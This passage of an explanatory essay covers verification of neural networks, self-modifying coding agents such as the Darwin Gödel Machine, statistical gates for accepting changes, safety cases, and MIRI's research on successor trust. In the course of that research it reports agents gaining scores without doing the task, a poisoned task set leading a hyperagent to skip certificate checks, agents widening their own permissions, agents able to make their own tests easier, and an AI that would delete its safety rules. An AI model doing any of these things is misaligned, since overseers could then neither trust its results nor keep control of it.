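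Moser and colleagues list what a gate needs to calculate exactly how well a successor will do in its surroundings. The number of steps must be fixed, the sets of possible actions and observations must be finite, and the gate must be able to calculate the exact probability of each observation after any sequence of events. It can then go through every possible history and add up the results. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, that is up to 10^20 histories for each successor. Even then, the answer is exact only for the surroundings as the gate describes them. If the description wrongly assumes that the camera never makes a mistake, the calculation won't reveal the error.

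### Networks that nobody wrote line by line

All this assumes that A1 can read its successor's code. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers adjusted in training. Nothing in them corresponds to the line "change the registers only if the checker accepts a proof". A designer can put such a checker around a network and treat the network's outputs as untrusted suggestions, but some successors will be safe only if the network itself behaves well.

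Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, and a typical one is local robustness. For example, the network must still classify a particular photograph of a cat as "cat" if each pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, in any combination. There are too many combinations to test, so a verifier works out limits on the values the network can calculate.

A very small network shows how. Its input, x, lies between −1 and 1, and it calculates

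a = the larger of 0 and x

b = the larger of 0 and −x

output = a + b

We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the property. We can get a tighter one by treating negative and positive inputs separately. If x is negative, a is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is positive, b is 0 and the output is again at most 1. The property therefore holds for every input.

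Splitting the inputs like this can take a great deal of computation. A network with 100 such units may have up to 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. Good verifiers calculate tighter limits so that they need far fewer splits. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the field's annual competition in 2026, works this way.

That competition gives a fair picture of what is possible. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The problems come from networks such as ACAS Xu, a small system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million learned numbers. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150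 for a wrong one, and scores zero if it runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

The organisers also had to deal with a small gap between what is proved about a network and what it does when run. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. If two answers are almost tied, rounding can change which one the network gives, so a verifier may correctly prove a property that the running network violates. For 2026 the organisers specified which software runs the networks and tightened the rules for counterexamples. They say that this makes borderline results repeatable but can't settle which are valid.

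Language models are even harder to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes their lack of transparency as a fundamental challenge for certifying them. The difficulty comes partly from their size and partly from the way they choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can get many different answers.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest models for which there are results of this kind. Its method finds upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a given test, such as not revealing a private email address. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable one that it hasn't settled yet. If finished responses that pass the test have a total probability of 90%, those that fail have 4%, and the remaining 6% is unsettled, then the probability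 of passing must be between 90% and 96%. Extending the tree further narrows this range.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied this method to five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, and tested for private information, insecure code and toxic language. It identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that draws random responses, with less computation. A network's size therefore doesn't by itself rule out exact results, but they depend on asking a narrow question, in this case about one prompt and one automatic test. The method can also estimate how common risky prompts are by checking a sample, but the estimate applies only to prompts of the kind sampled.

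A computer has to be able to carry out the test, and Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Neither does "this successor still has its parent's goals", which also covers everything the successor will do rather than the wording of one reply. The method would also have to determine the test's outcome for all but a 100-billionth of the probability to show that a model fails the email test less than once in 100 billion responses, the risk per change that Fallenstein wanted. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, and the result would hold for only one prompt.

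## How do self-modifying systems built without proofs earn trust?

Nobody can prove that a language model will keep an email address private, so a proof that its successor has the right goals is unlikely to come soon. Engineers have built self-modifying systems without such proofs. They test each new version on a set of tasks and use the results to decide what to do with it.

Most of these systems are coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is a program that gives the model instructions, lets it use tools such as a file editor, and controls what happens to its answers. The harness is ordinary code, so an agent that is good at editing code can edit its own harness.

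### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, made the clearest break with proof. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system therefore tries changes and measures the results. It starts with one coding agent in an archive and then repeats these steps:

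1. Pick a parent from the archive. The system favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
2. Show the parent the records of its own attempts at the test tasks, and have it propose a new feature for itself.
3. Have the parent write the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

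The last step doesn't require the new agent to be better than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a system that accepted only higher scores would have discarded both. When the researchers ran the system without an archive, so each agent had to build on the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder and the final scores were lower.

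The main run lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repair jobs from real open-source Python projects, and the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were practical, such as making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best.

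The gains also carried over to other tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although the run had never used Polyglot. But the SWE-bench problems are public, and Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that they were in language models' training data. If so, an agent may reproduce a known repair instead of working it out. This casts more doubt on the 50% score than on the improvement, because the first agent used the same language model.

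The agents could rewrite their harness but not that model, which did most of the reasoning. They also could not change how they were judged, because the tests and the program that chose parents and kept the archive stayed fixed.

### What the family tree records

The archive keeps every agent's code, its changes from its parent's code, and its test results. An auditor who wants to know why the best agent edits files as it does can trace the feature back to agent 24 and read the change. Earlier agents could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. Agent 24 has a command that replaces one piece of text and makes no edit if that text is missing or occurs more than once. The change came with tests for both cases. If the command later turned out to be faulty, the auditor could find every descendant that inherited it and go back to an earlier version.

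Some variants gained score without doing the intended task, and the record of changes showed how.

Each new agent ran before any person had audited it, so the researchers kept the agents in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer and under strict time limits, and didn't use them for real work. The record also covers only the harness, so it doesn't show why the language model proposed a feature, which depends on the model's learned parameters.

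A test score is weak evidence about whether any single change helped. Suppose an agent has an independent 20% chance of solving each task and takes a 60-task test 80 times without changing. It has a 58% chance of solving at least 20 tasks, or 33%, on at least one of those attempts. Luck can therefore explain much of the difference between an agent and its parent, though not a rise from 20% to 50%. The researchers retested the most promising agents on 200 tasks for this reason. Even then, the typical error for an agent that solves half of them is about 3.5 percentage points.

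### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's score is also a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's method on 60 SWE-bench tasks and compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was only between 0.29 and 0.41, depending on how they weighted the results.

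Their own method chooses parents by pooling an agent's results with those of all its descendants. For example:

| Agent | Own results | Descendants' results | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 40 of 100 | 52 of 120 (43%) |
| B | 9 of 20 | 60 of 100 | 69 of 120 (58%) |

Agent A has the better score, but B is more likely to be the next parent. On the same 60 tasks, this method produced an agent that solved 56.7%, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's method. The difference is two tasks, so the more convincing result is that this method used less than half as much processor time. Because models may already have seen SWE-bench problems, the researchers also tested an agent on a newer collection, where it solved 27.0%, against a previous best of 24.7%.

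Wang and colleagues prove that a system able to predict exactly how good an agent's descendants would become could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But they assume that only the final agent's score counts and that people can repeat every test from the same starting point. Under these assumptions, a bad rewrite only wastes some time. Fallenstein, by contrast, was worried about rewrites that nobody could undo. The method has no stated limit on how often it may select a worse agent, but such a limit is hardly necessary in a sandbox.

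### A budget for mistakes

Mistakes matter more when each accepted version replaces the one in use. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing the test, a system that tests 100 of them will almost certainly accept at least one.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the chance of a mistake over the whole series. The designers choose a total, such as 5%, and divide it among the attempts. One way is to give attempt number k

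5% / (k(k + 1))

The first attempt is allowed a 2.5% chance of a mistake, the second about 0.83%, the third about 0.42%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5% however many attempts there are. The chance that at least one of several mistakes happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the mistakes are independent. So the chance that the system *ever* accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

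The system can decide each attempt by a kind of bet. It starts with $1 and compares the old and new versions on fresh tasks, one at a time. Let X be 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. In a simple version, the system always stakes a tenth of its money on the new version, so each comparison multiplies the money by

1 + 0.1X

If the new version is no better than the old one, this game is at best fair, and the theorem behind Steinhardt's martingale limits the chance that the money ever reaches $40 to at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The system therefore accepts the new version on the first attempt if the money reaches $40. By the tenth attempt, the threshold is $2,200. People can check the running total as often as they like, because the theorem covers every moment of the game.

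Steinhardt wanted a martingale to limit the danger from an AI. This one limits only mistakes about which version is better at the tasks.

Wu and colleagues tried a related test on a program that sorts images into 100 categories. The first proposed version had received further training, with smaller adjustments at each step. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, the new version got 3,941 right that the old one got wrong, and the old one got 954 right that the new one got wrong, so the system accepted the change. The second proposal had looked slightly better during development, but it got 401 images right that the current version got wrong and 405 wrong that the current version got right, so the system kept its current version. A final check on separate images supported both decisions. The accepted change had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have made almost no difference.

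In simulations, the budget for the whole series helped less than one might expect. In one set of 2,000 runs, a system that accepted any change that looked good on eight tasks made at least one mistake in 76.5% of runs. The system with the budget made none, but a system that allowed a 5% chance of a mistake on each attempt also made none and needed fewer comparisons. In other simulations, the budget prevented mistakes, but nearly all of these were changes that would have made no difference, and the system with the budget also accepted fewer useful changes.

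### What an average leaves out

The evidence needed for each attempt grows surprisingly slowly. Let μ be the true improvement, α the permitted chance of accepting a useless change, and β the chance of missing the improvement. If the number of comparisons, n, is fixed in advance, one of the tests in the paper works whenever

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For an improvement of one percentage point and a 10% chance of missing it, this gives:

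| Attempt | Permitted chance of a mistake | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | about 240,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 20 million | about 630,000 |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 20 billion billion | about 1.3 million |

These numbers are far below the 300 billion trials that Fallenstein's standard would require. Those trials would show that a rewrite almost never destroys the AI's goals, while the comparisons in the table show only that a new version does better on average on tasks like the ones in the test.

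Suppose a new version is one point better at ordinary tasks but deletes a customer's records once per million tasks. The first test has about a 21% chance of including such a task. If it does, the deletion counts as a single failure, the same as a misspelled file name. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

They also show that if the system can collect only a limited amount of evidence (in a technical sense) for each attempt, it will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, because its error budget runs down, much as the agents that started with PA+3 ran out of weaker theories. Designers may be able to avoid this by collecting more evidence for later attempts, a remedy those agents didn't have.

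### Keeping what already worked

A higher average can also hide losses on tasks the old version did well. To prevent this, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements. A new version must gain enough on the tasks the old one failed, and its results on the tasks the old one got right must not change by more than a set amount on average, in either direction.

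Suppose the old version fails 40% of its tasks, and the new one succeeds at a quarter of those. That adds 10 percentage points to the overall score. If results on the other 60% of tasks change by at most 5 points on average, the new version can lose at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 points there. The overall gain is therefore at least 7 points, minus an allowance for measurement error. The system accepts the change only if the result is positive.

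The chances of a mistake add up over the series here too, so designers have to keep their sum small. If no mistake happens, the guaranteed gains add up, so five changes with a guaranteed gain of 2 points each leave the system at least 10 points better than when it started.

However, the system stops accepting improvements before it reaches a perfect score, because the rule counts the whole permitted change as a possible loss even when a new version has lost nothing. With a permitted change of 5 points and measurement errors of 2 points, the rule rejects any further improvement once an agent solves about 93% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues show that separate evidence about each new version's actual losses can raise this limit.

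Designers also have to decide which version to compare each update with. Researchers who study medical software use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can occur when an update is accepted as long as it isn't much worse than the last approved version. If each update may be one point worse than the one before it, ten updates can make the software ten points worse. An AI's behaviour could drift in the same way if each check allowed a small difference from the parent and nobody compared the new version with the original.

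Safety tests need their own limit on how much an agent's score may change, because a limit on the average across all tasks can miss a failure on the few that test safety. Suppose that one task in 1,000 is a request the agent should refuse. If the old version always refuses and the new one never does, the average changes by only about 0.1 points, far below the limit of 5. To apply a separate limit, people have to know which tasks test safety.

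### Who may change the gate

These acceptance rules work only if the system can't rewrite the part that applies them. Wu and colleagues protect the test procedure, access to the test data, and the record of the remaining error budget. Any change to this protected layer needs a separate justification.

This design also uses a fixed verifier, but with tests in place of proofs. It avoids the Löbian obstacle by dropping the naturalistic principle. The gate only compares scores and never has to approve another gate.

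People can take part in the later decisions too. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of agents in everyday use and tests the changes against failures that came up during that use. MOSS deploys a new version only if the user approves it, and restores the old one if the new one fails its health checks. But a user who learns that the reported failures are gone may still know little about what else has changed.

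*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a ledger that lets auditors check the whole series of changes afterwards. For each proposed change, a certificate records the decision and how much of the error budget it used. The certificates' guarantees depend on theorems, most of which assume that the data and tests come from outside the system. Sengupta's agent produces some of its own, such as tests for the bugs it is trying to fix. Sengupta says that whether the guarantees still hold in that case is an open conjecture.

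The experiments are also inconclusive. With the additional methods, one language model solved 34 of 52 SWE-bench problems instead of 29, but each result came from a single run. The gate meant to check changes to the harness was left out of these runs because it took too long to use.

*Hyperagents* (2026) further reduces the fixed part of the system. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turned an agent's test records into instructions for its next change. A hyperagent can rewrite this procedure as well as its methods for doing the tasks. This lets the system get better at improving itself, but a fault in the procedure can affect every later version.

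### Higher scores and lost safeguards

The security researchers Roesner and Kohno showed how such a fault can spread by giving a hyperagent a contaminated set of coding tasks, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026). The tasks involved connections with self-signed certificates. A certificate is meant to confirm that a program has reached the right website, but no outside authority vouches for a self-signed one. The hyperagent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check.

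Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code even for harmless tasks where there was no reason to skip any checks. Like one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's barnacles, the instruction kept causing this problem through further rounds of improvement on clean tasks, presumably because a program can do its job without checking certificates.

*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that update themselves, tested for this kind of harm more widely. It compared agents that kept updating with matched agents that didn't, and traced each violation to the update behind it. Changes that helped with one task could lead an agent to break a safety rule in a later one. Faulty tools and skills were a particular problem because the agent saved and reused them. Changes to an agent's memory were more likely to widen what it believed it had permission to do. For example, an agent might remember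 that it may delete files but forget that this applied only to one folder.

Monitoring an agent's written reasoning gave a useful warning when the risk was explicit in its plan. It didn't work for defects hidden in saved tools, because the agent could use a tool without mentioning its defect. In those cases, people had to inspect what the agent produced.

A system's test scores can rise even when its ability does not. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which the scores a system used to accept changes went up while its answers, judged from outside, became less correct. Moser and colleagues constructed a theoretical example of the same decline. If a system can also revise its own tests, a higher score may only mean that the tests have become easier.

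The survey's main criticism is that, when researchers study systems that can revise their own improvement procedures, they measure gains in ability more directly than whether safety constraints have survived and whether people can still intervene. Pu and colleagues want evidence of all three from the same system over the same series of versions. If one study shows that system A improves and another shows that system B stays safe, we still don't know whether any system does both.

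They also propose a better way to judge a new improvement procedure. Researchers would start two runs from the same version, one with the old procedure and one with the new, give them equal budgets, and compare the versions that each run produces. If they tested only the first new version, they could see a quick gain but miss a long decline after it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system can improve itself substantially without proving anything about its successors, so self-improvement doesn't require solving the Löbian obstacle. But its scores are evidence only of coding ability, and a successor with harmful goals could repair Python programs just as well.

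### An argument in place of a proof

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have long had to justify systems that they can't prove safe. One method is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Here is what a safety case might look like for a self-modifying agent that works with a company's customer records. The main claim is that no version of the agent will send the records outside the company. Three smaller claims support it:

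- All of the agent's network traffic goes through a filter.
- The agent can't change the filter or go around it.
- The filter blocks customer records in any form the agent might send them.

An auditor can examine each claim separately and ask for the kind of evidence that suits it. Engineers might establish the first by inspecting the network, and parts of the second by formal verification. Evidence for the third depends on tests in which people or other AIs try to get records past the filter.

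The first two claims may hold for every successor, whatever its code, but the third may not, because a cleverer successor might find a new way to disguise the records. Testers at least as inventive as the new version would have to repeat the tests of the third claim whenever the agent became much more capable.

A safety case can also make missing evidence obvious. If it included the claim "the new version has the same goals as the old one", that claim would need evidence. Neither high scores on coding tasks nor a record showing that every change passed its tests would support it.

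## What became of MIRI's plan for an AI whose changes could be checked?

A safety case for a self-modifying AI needs evidence about the AI's goals, which test scores don't provide. MIRI hoped developers could get that evidence by building an AI whose thinking they understood. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described such a project as the most likely route to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.

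In MIRI's description, the first AGI does only a few jobs in science and engineering, just enough to produce a technology that removes the immediate danger of an AI catastrophe. (MIRI didn't name the technology.) People then have time to decide what they want from more powerful AIs and to learn how to build them safely.

In MIRI's plan, the developers know what problem each part of the AI is solving and how the parts work together. They can state and check every assumption behind their belief that the AI is safe, and they only make changes that let them still fully explain it. Suppose the AI is designing a vaccine, and a change makes the part that plans experiments twice as fast, but nobody can tell what that part is calculating anymore. MIRI's developers would reject the new version, while the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep it if that version could still edit code.

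This is auditable self-modification with people as the auditors. They need the kind of explanation that security engineers can give of why a well-designed program has no hidden weaknesses, rather than a formal proof. But the explanation has to cover how the AI reasons, and no one can yet explain that for a large neural network.

According to *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, MIRI wanted to clear up enough confusion for other developers to recognise and choose designs they could understand. It wasn't planning to build this AI itself. The post also clarified that developers of a "minimal aligned AGI" were supposed to keep its abilities to a minimum while doing all the safety work they could. Some readers had thought "minimal" referred to the safety work. The AI should still fail safely if it turned out much smarter than its developers intended.

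### If the AI never rewrote itself

An AI would be easier to understand if it never rewrote itself. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page that one commenter took to reflect Yudkowsky's views, describes such an AI. People understand all of its algorithms, watch its work continuously, and don't let it improve itself. It gets its power from running those algorithms on a very large number of computers. Many problems, including how to keep its way of thinking stable, would be much simpler with this design.

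MIRI didn't restrict itself to such designs, partly because nobody knew whether they could compete with AIs that improved themselves.

A ban on self-improvement may also be hard to enforce. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic faster, so they built calculators. An AI could similarly build something outside itself that thinks the way it would prefer to, and its supervisors might not always notice. So designers would still want an AI that was fairly content with how it already thought, and to build one they would need to understand what makes an AI want to change itself.

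One commenter on the page saw no real difference between self-modification and AIs doing AI research. If an AI starts building uncontrolled AIs of its own accord, the commenter argued, its designers have already failed to control the first one. Another commenter replied that AIs may become good at designing AIs long before they can help control them. The second commenter cited Eurisko, an early program that improved itself to some extent but left every problem of control to its programmer, Douglas Lenat. A project with a large enough lead could avoid the problem by skipping any improvements that would make its AI hard to understand.

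In MIRI's 2017 picture, people would approve the changes, so an AI didn't have to prove that its successor was safe. Research on successor trust could still help these people, because even an AI that doesn't rewrite itself may have to rely on its own later decisions, like the agent that could change only one register a day.

### From the 2013 paper to the reviews of 2016

After the 2013 paper, MIRI included successor trust in its first research agenda, Agent Foundations, published in 2014, along with logical uncertainty and decision theory. In 2015 MIRI published both its overview of successor trust, *Vingean Reflection*, and Fallenstein and Kumar's work in HOL4.

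By then Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who also listed MIRI as an affiliation, had objected to the whole approach. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he pointed out that AI's recent successes had come after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. He also argued that an AI's proofs about the outside world were no more certain than statistics, because such proofs have to assume how likely various observations are and how reliable the AI's memory is. If those assumptions are wrong, so is the conclusion.

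Hibbard also proposed a way around the Löbian obstacle. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, so he thought an AI could manage with a theory about finitely many things. In a theory whose only numbers are 0, 1 and 2, "φ(n) for every n" means "φ(0), φ(1) and φ(2)". A calculation can therefore show whether any sentence in the theory is true or false, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply.

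The calculation is infeasible with realistic numbers. Two 64-bit registers have 2^128 possible settings, and a parent that checked every case would be predicting its successor in detail. Hibbard accepted that a real agent would have to search for proofs and might not find them. He thought this mattered less, because a theory about a finite world is consistent, so the successor could never prove a contradiction. But the parent has to establish, in its own theory, that whatever its successor proves is true. Hibbard thought Gödel's theorem doesn't apply because a finite theory can't make statements about all proofs. For the same reason, his parent couldn't state what it needs to know. His point about statistical learning has held up much better.

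In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed five of MIRI's recent results. Its four technical advisers included Christiano and Steinhardt, and it commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on Agent Foundations, about as much as a bright graduate student might make in one to three years without supervision. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

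This judgement was mostly about MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, the subject of four of the five results. The fifth, Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, received the most favourable assessment. Its outside reviewer considered it impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done. All five results came from the previous 18 months, so the review didn't cover the 2013 paper.

But its other criticism did apply to successor trust. The advisers strongly agreed that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced AI that transformed the world within 20 years. Open Philanthropy said that its view of the agenda's value was tentative, and that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

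### What Soares conceded

One adviser thought the difficulties logical systems have in reasoning about themselves were unlikely to be serious for practical AIs, which could judge their own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use. The adviser also doubted that anyone would understand practical AIs well enough to prove much about them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed with most of this in his point-by-point reply to the reviewers, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). He thought advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for reasoning about claims such as "this program outputs 7".

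Another adviser expected AIs to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, it probably won't work very well either. His argument is a reason to understand self-reference in general, but it doesn't show that practical AIs will run into trouble. Soares himself noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time.

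He suggested that he and the advisers really disagreed about two other things. He thought they underestimated how hard it would be to make an AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasoned. He also thought basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first more easily than they believed.

The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper pointed out that it included no realistic example and apparently no working program for checking proofs inside the inner copy of HOL. Soares agreed with the reviewer's overview and reported that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed further development. He added that MIRI wanted to encourage researchers in program verification to develop tools for systems that change themselves, and had never meant to build an AI out of such theorem provers.

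### The research MIRI kept private

In early 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a new programme based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. One aim, according to *2018 Update* (Soares 2018), was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers to reduce errors. The alternative would be as widely useful but would produce AIs whose inner workings people could see. It didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use, and Soares didn't expect it to identify photographs of cats any time soon. This work was probably the closest MIRI came to working directly on the understandable AI it had described in 2017.

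MIRI kept most of the results private, in case they also helped people build more powerful AIs. Soares gave two examples to explain the worry. A program that uses interval arithmetic might give the square root of 2 as "between 1.41 and 1.42" instead of "1.41". This makes the program's answers more trustworthy but doesn't make it faster, so MIRI would gladly publish a discovery like that. But probability theory eventually helped researchers develop neural networks that classify images. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make. It knew that secrecy would deprive it of useful outside criticism, and the secrecy also left outsiders unable to judge the work.

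Meanwhile, MIRI continued its research on Agent Foundations, which it divided into four areas in 2017. Trust in successors, the subject of the whole 2013 paper, became one topic under "robust delegation", together with the problem of teaching an AI what people value. Demski and Scott Garrabrant used much the same division in *Embedded Agency* (2018), an introduction to the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

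Soares announced in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on the new programme. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." In that year's fundraising post, MIRI called several of its other recent results small by comparison. Neither announcement explained the solution, and the paper wasn't among the work that MIRI highlighted at the end of 2020. The claim is therefore not good evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

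### Which programme failed?

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different ideas.

Soares was describing the mostly unpublished work that began in 2017, although his statement is sometimes taken as an admission that MIRI's older research had failed. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise says that the disappointing progress was on the research described in the 2018 update. When people discussing the announcement online took it to mean MIRI was giving up on Agent Foundations, a MIRI employee replied that this work was continuing.

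According to a broader statement posted online in 2021, Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past research efforts on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend) had failed. That may well include tiling, but the statement doesn't distinguish between programmes. A later update on MIRI's work in 2021 and 2022 repeated Soares's verdict on the research begun in 2017.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgement was about the whole field and didn't depend on any finding that agents can't trust their successors. Demski left MIRI that year and announced it in a LessWrong post called *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

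### Why did the plan fail?

Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 update gives the Löbian obstacle as a reason for changing course, even though the obstacle comes from a theorem that seems to forbid just what MIRI wanted. Soares believed in 2018 that he had solved the tiling problem, yet he gave up on the larger programme two years later. The obstacle may still have caused trouble in the private research, since he listed flaws in the underlying theory as one possible cause of failure. The others were the difficulty of the subject and MIRI's mistakes in carrying out the work, and he didn't know which was responsible.

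The documents contain much better evidence for two reasons, slow progress and a short deadline, which Soares treated as one. Research that would take 50 years is worth doing if AGI is 100 years away, but not if it is 20 years away and some quicker approach might work. He thought MIRI was moving too slowly for the time it probably had. In 2018, many of its staff were already somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning, although they disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive.

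A lack of money doesn't explain much of what happened to the plan. MIRI's spending rose from about $1.65 million in 2015 to over $7.4 million in 2020, the year Open Philanthropy contributed $4.38 million despite its earlier doubts.

Deep learning contributed to the failure mainly by limiting the time available. It also explains why nobody else built the AI that MIRI described, which MIRI's own troubles don't explain. The plan needed leading developers to choose understandable designs early, because MIRI expected that making most other designs safe afterwards would take years. Soares knew that developers might not do so. He wrote that evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding it, and that people could reach AGI in a similar way, by trial and improvement. Developers later built their most capable systems from large trained networks. Soares had hoped that basic research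 could change which kind of AI came first, but so far events have favoured Open Philanthropy's advisers on that point.

Even if MIRI had published a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle in 2015, the plan would probably have fared much the same. Developers would have had a better theory of how a proof-based agent can trust its successors, but they still wouldn't have had a proof-based agent that could compete with a neural network.

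### Demski's case for continuing

Demski still thinks tiling may be the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, because it directly addresses how people can justifiably trust an AI. When he looked for collaborators in late 2024, he knew of nobody else from the earlier work still pursuing tiling. He had no funding for the project and asked applicants for ten hours a week.

One of his reasons applies even if people never mean to let an AI rewrite itself. If the AI would remove its safeguards given the chance, people have to make sure it never gets one. Suppose a company gives an AI a rule against sending customer records outside the company, and the AI would delete the rule if it could. A single mistake in one file's permissions might let it do so. An AI that would choose to keep the rule is safer, because the same mistake would do no harm. Tiling research is the study of which rules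 and designs an AI would choose to keep.

Demski also uses tiling to test theories of rational choice. He counts it against a theory if an agent that follows it would rewrite itself to follow a different one. Most existing theories fail this test. He hopes the theories that pass will also help people make better decisions about AI.

Demski's larger ambition is to extend the results from AIs that trust other AIs to people who trust AIs. Existing theorems assume that the agent's goals are completely settled, but people often don't know exactly what they want, disagree with one another, and describe the world in different terms from an AI. A patient may ask an AI for the best treatment before she has decided how much pain she would accept for another year of life. Demski wants a theory of how an AI could faithfully serve someone like her, and eventually groups of people who want different things.

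He expects tiling results to need much more work before they offer practical advice that isn't obvious, and he thinks short AI timelines are one reason so few people work on them. He prefers to look for safety criteria that many researchers could accept and that might be applied to commercial AI, perhaps through regulation. For that to happen, someone would also have to show that a trained network resembles the agents in the theorems closely enough for the results to apply to it.
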